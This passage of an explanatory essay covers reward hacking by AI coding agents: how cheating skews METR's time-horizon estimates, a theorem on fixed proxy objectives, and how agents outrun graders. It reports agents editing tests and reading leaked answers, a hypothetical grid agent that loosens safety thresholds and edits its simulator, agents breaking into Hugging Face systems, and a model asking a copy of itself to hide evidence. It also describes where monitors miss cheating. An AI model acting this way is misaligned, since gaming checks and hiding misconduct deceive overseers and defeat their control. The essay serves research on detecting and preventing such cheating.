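| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figures differ so much because they depend on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The corresponding time horizons are below 16 hours, exactly 16 hours and well above 16 hours. Long tasks are scarce, so the scoring of a few runs can change the estimate substantially.

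METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The lowest number, which counts cheating as failure, probably understates what Sol can do, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't cheated. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several informative long tasks. It also inflates the estimate if Sol mostly cheated on tasks it would otherwise have failed. The highest number measures Sol's ability to satisfy the scorer by any means, and is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

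METR believed, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That best fits the low figure of 11.3 hours, which is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer.

In the terms used for reward models, this is an enormous shortfall. An unmonitored scorer would have produced a time horizon at least 24 times as long as the strict count did. The shortfall is not evidence of a reversal, because even under the strict count Sol gets credit for tasks that take a skilled person more than a day of work.

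Opportunity also affects how often agents cheat. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier METR study of OpenAI's o3, which found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because o3 could see the scoring function in the first set. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

### A theorem about very capable optimizers

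In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider a far more capable agent than any of these. It knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Its objective scores outcomes, not actions, and stays fixed once the agent starts.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best result available without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there. The second is the best result of expertly optimizing an objective unrelated to what the designer wants, which could rearrange the world until little of value remains. They assume the second baseline is much worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold between them.

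Their main theorem is that staying above the threshold requires the proxy to contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two weighted coins. One comes up heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the other with probability V + σ/2, where V and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward at the second baseline.

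Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and the outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 equal groups. The agent can reach only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in every group. Identifying a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits, so the proxy needs about 20,000 bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit. If the agent can reach only one outcome in a billion, the proxy needs 20 billion bits.

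Aouad and colleagues describe this result as catastrophic performance "with high probability", but the theorem is about expected value, which a moderate chance of a very bad outcome can push below the threshold.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator to keep the tests passing. The designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but they argue that there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

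The theorem's least realistic assumption, which the proof by Aouad and colleagues shares, is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one blackout is bad tells you nothing about whether the next one would be. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known classes, where all outcomes in a class have the same reward. They argue that this hardly reduces the requirement, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

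That is doubtful for broad classes. Suppose each class contains 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible. The chance that a class contains at least one possible outcome is then 63%, so the multiplier 1/p falls from 1,000 to 1.6. An electricity grid, for example, can keep running in many ways, and some of them will nearly always be possible. So the amount of information required depends on how possible outcomes are spread across the classes, which the theorem does not specify.

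A rich proxy may also contain more information than the bound requires. Twenty billion bits is 2.5 gigabytes, less than the storage needed for many language models, and developers usually build reward models from language models trained on a great deal of text about what people want. However, only part of this information concerns human values, and Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

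The other assumptions describe an unsupervised agent. In practice, companies do revise their objectives, and Marklund and colleagues name continual learning of people's preferences as a promising remedy. They also acknowledge that today's systems stop learning before release and don't explicitly maximize an objective in use, but they leave open when such systems are safe. The theorem is a good reason not to give an extremely capable optimizer a fixed objective, but it doesn't establish how capable an agent has to be before a fixed objective becomes dangerous.

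### How agents could outrun their graders

Agents far short of that ideal could still exceed their graders' ability to score them accurately if they search more widely, train for longer, interfere with the grader or produce work that judges can't assess.

Wider search makes rare exploits common, as best-of-n sampling did with the flaw found in one answer in 1,000. *SpecBench* found that the gap between measured and real gains widened as agents took more steps. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on normal repair tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. More capable models also find new exploits. Among the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both models passed, there were 70 where only GPT-5.6 Sol had violations and 1 where only GPT-5.1 did.

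Developers can also use the same search to improve their graders. Luo and colleagues describe a procedure in which one model attacks a grader, a second repairs it and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. The attacker could exploit 16% of 1,968 tasks using only the task description. On KernelBench, the repairs cut the attacker's success rate from 62% to 0%. This works well for code because, as in Go, a program can confirm that an attack succeeded. But the 0% applies only to the attacks that were tried, and a new adversary was later able to beat the repaired KataGo.

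With longer training, an agent that accidentally finds a leaked answer in one task can learn to look for leaks in others, because each rewarded use of a leak makes it more likely to search again. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested searched for leaked answers in an environment that contained none, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to training environments that did leak answers.

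Optimists can answer that training against imperfect graders has still produced real ability. Sol can do long tasks even when every detected cheat counts as a failure, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at most of the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* without a detected exploit. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, models learned well from a check with many random errors but much less well from some checks with systematic errors. These results are good evidence that flawed graders don't prevent learning, but weaker evidence about how much the flaws reduce it, because nobody has compared a frontier model with an otherwise identical one trained only on clean tasks. Developers have also begun to clean up the tasks. Luo and colleagues report that the team behind MiMo-V2.6 uses a dedicated agent to search training environments for leaks, and that DeepSeek restricted file and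 network access after its agents looked for answers in unintended places.

Interfering with the grader does more damage than exploiting a flaw in it, because a score that the agent can set for itself contains no information about the work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes that exploitation escalates as models become more capable. They first exaggerate surface features such as length, then produce reasoning that looks sound but isn't, then exploit the biases of a particular judge, and finally tamper with the tests, logs or tools people use to observe them. This order is a hypothesis, and simple tampering can come early, since deleting a test takes little skill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how they were scored.

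Developers can respond by limiting agents' access to the grader. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on normal tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code that recognized particular tests.

Luo and colleagues' repairs show that patching can work but is hard to get right. On one task, they removed the official fix from the version history, and the recorded exploit stopped working. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and a model read it in one of seven new attempts. After they deleted the copy, four more attempts produced one honest pass and no cheating. In another task, three models had downloaded a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. With the internet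 blocked, Fable 5 succeeded honestly in one of three attempts, and the other models failed every time. Replaying an old exploit is therefore not enough to validate a patch, and developers also have to let capable agents try the task again.

All of these fixes depend on somebody noticing the exploit. Zhong and colleagues found that language models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger repair tasks. If agents' work keeps getting longer and more complex, monitors may miss more cheating, just as time-limited evaluators accepted wrong programs that were harder to read. A fall in recorded violations could then mean that agents have become more honest or better at hiding violations. METR warns about the second possibility. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence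 of misbehaviour.

Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, OpenAI's monitoring found it, and OpenAI had avoided training on the model's written reasoning, a practice that might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. In a small test, Luo and colleagues' reviewers agreed with both human labellers on all 31 runs where the humans agreed with each other. But the humans disagreed on the other 8 of the 39 runs they examined, and a capable agent could most easily escape notice in cases that people find difficult.

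### Measurements that would show who is ahead

The violation rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would be much more informative if evaluators gave successive models the same tasks, the same number of attempts and the same access to leaked answers. They would also need to report honest successes as well as violations. The skeptics' case would be stronger if a model left an open version history alone and still solved as many tasks. If violations disappear only when evaluators close the leak, then the grader has improved but the model has not, and violations are likely to return with the next leak.

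Evaluators also need to know how much cheating they miss. They can measure this by running agents on tasks like those in *ImpossibleBench*, where every pass is a known violation, and recording the share of violations their monitors catch. A low reported rate of cheating doesn't show that cheating is rare if that share falls from one generation of agents to the next, but a share that rises even as the tasks get longer suggests that judges are keeping pace with the agents. The tasks have to resemble ordinary assignments, because an agent that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

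Researchers could measure the safe range directly. For a fixed grader, they would raise the number of steps or attempts, record where performance on hidden tests peaks, and repeat this with newer agents. In the creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, larger policies peaked earlier in training but reached a higher peak. An earlier peak with the same grader would mean that capability is shrinking the safe range. Pairing each generation of agents with the best grader of its time would show whether better graders are restoring that range.
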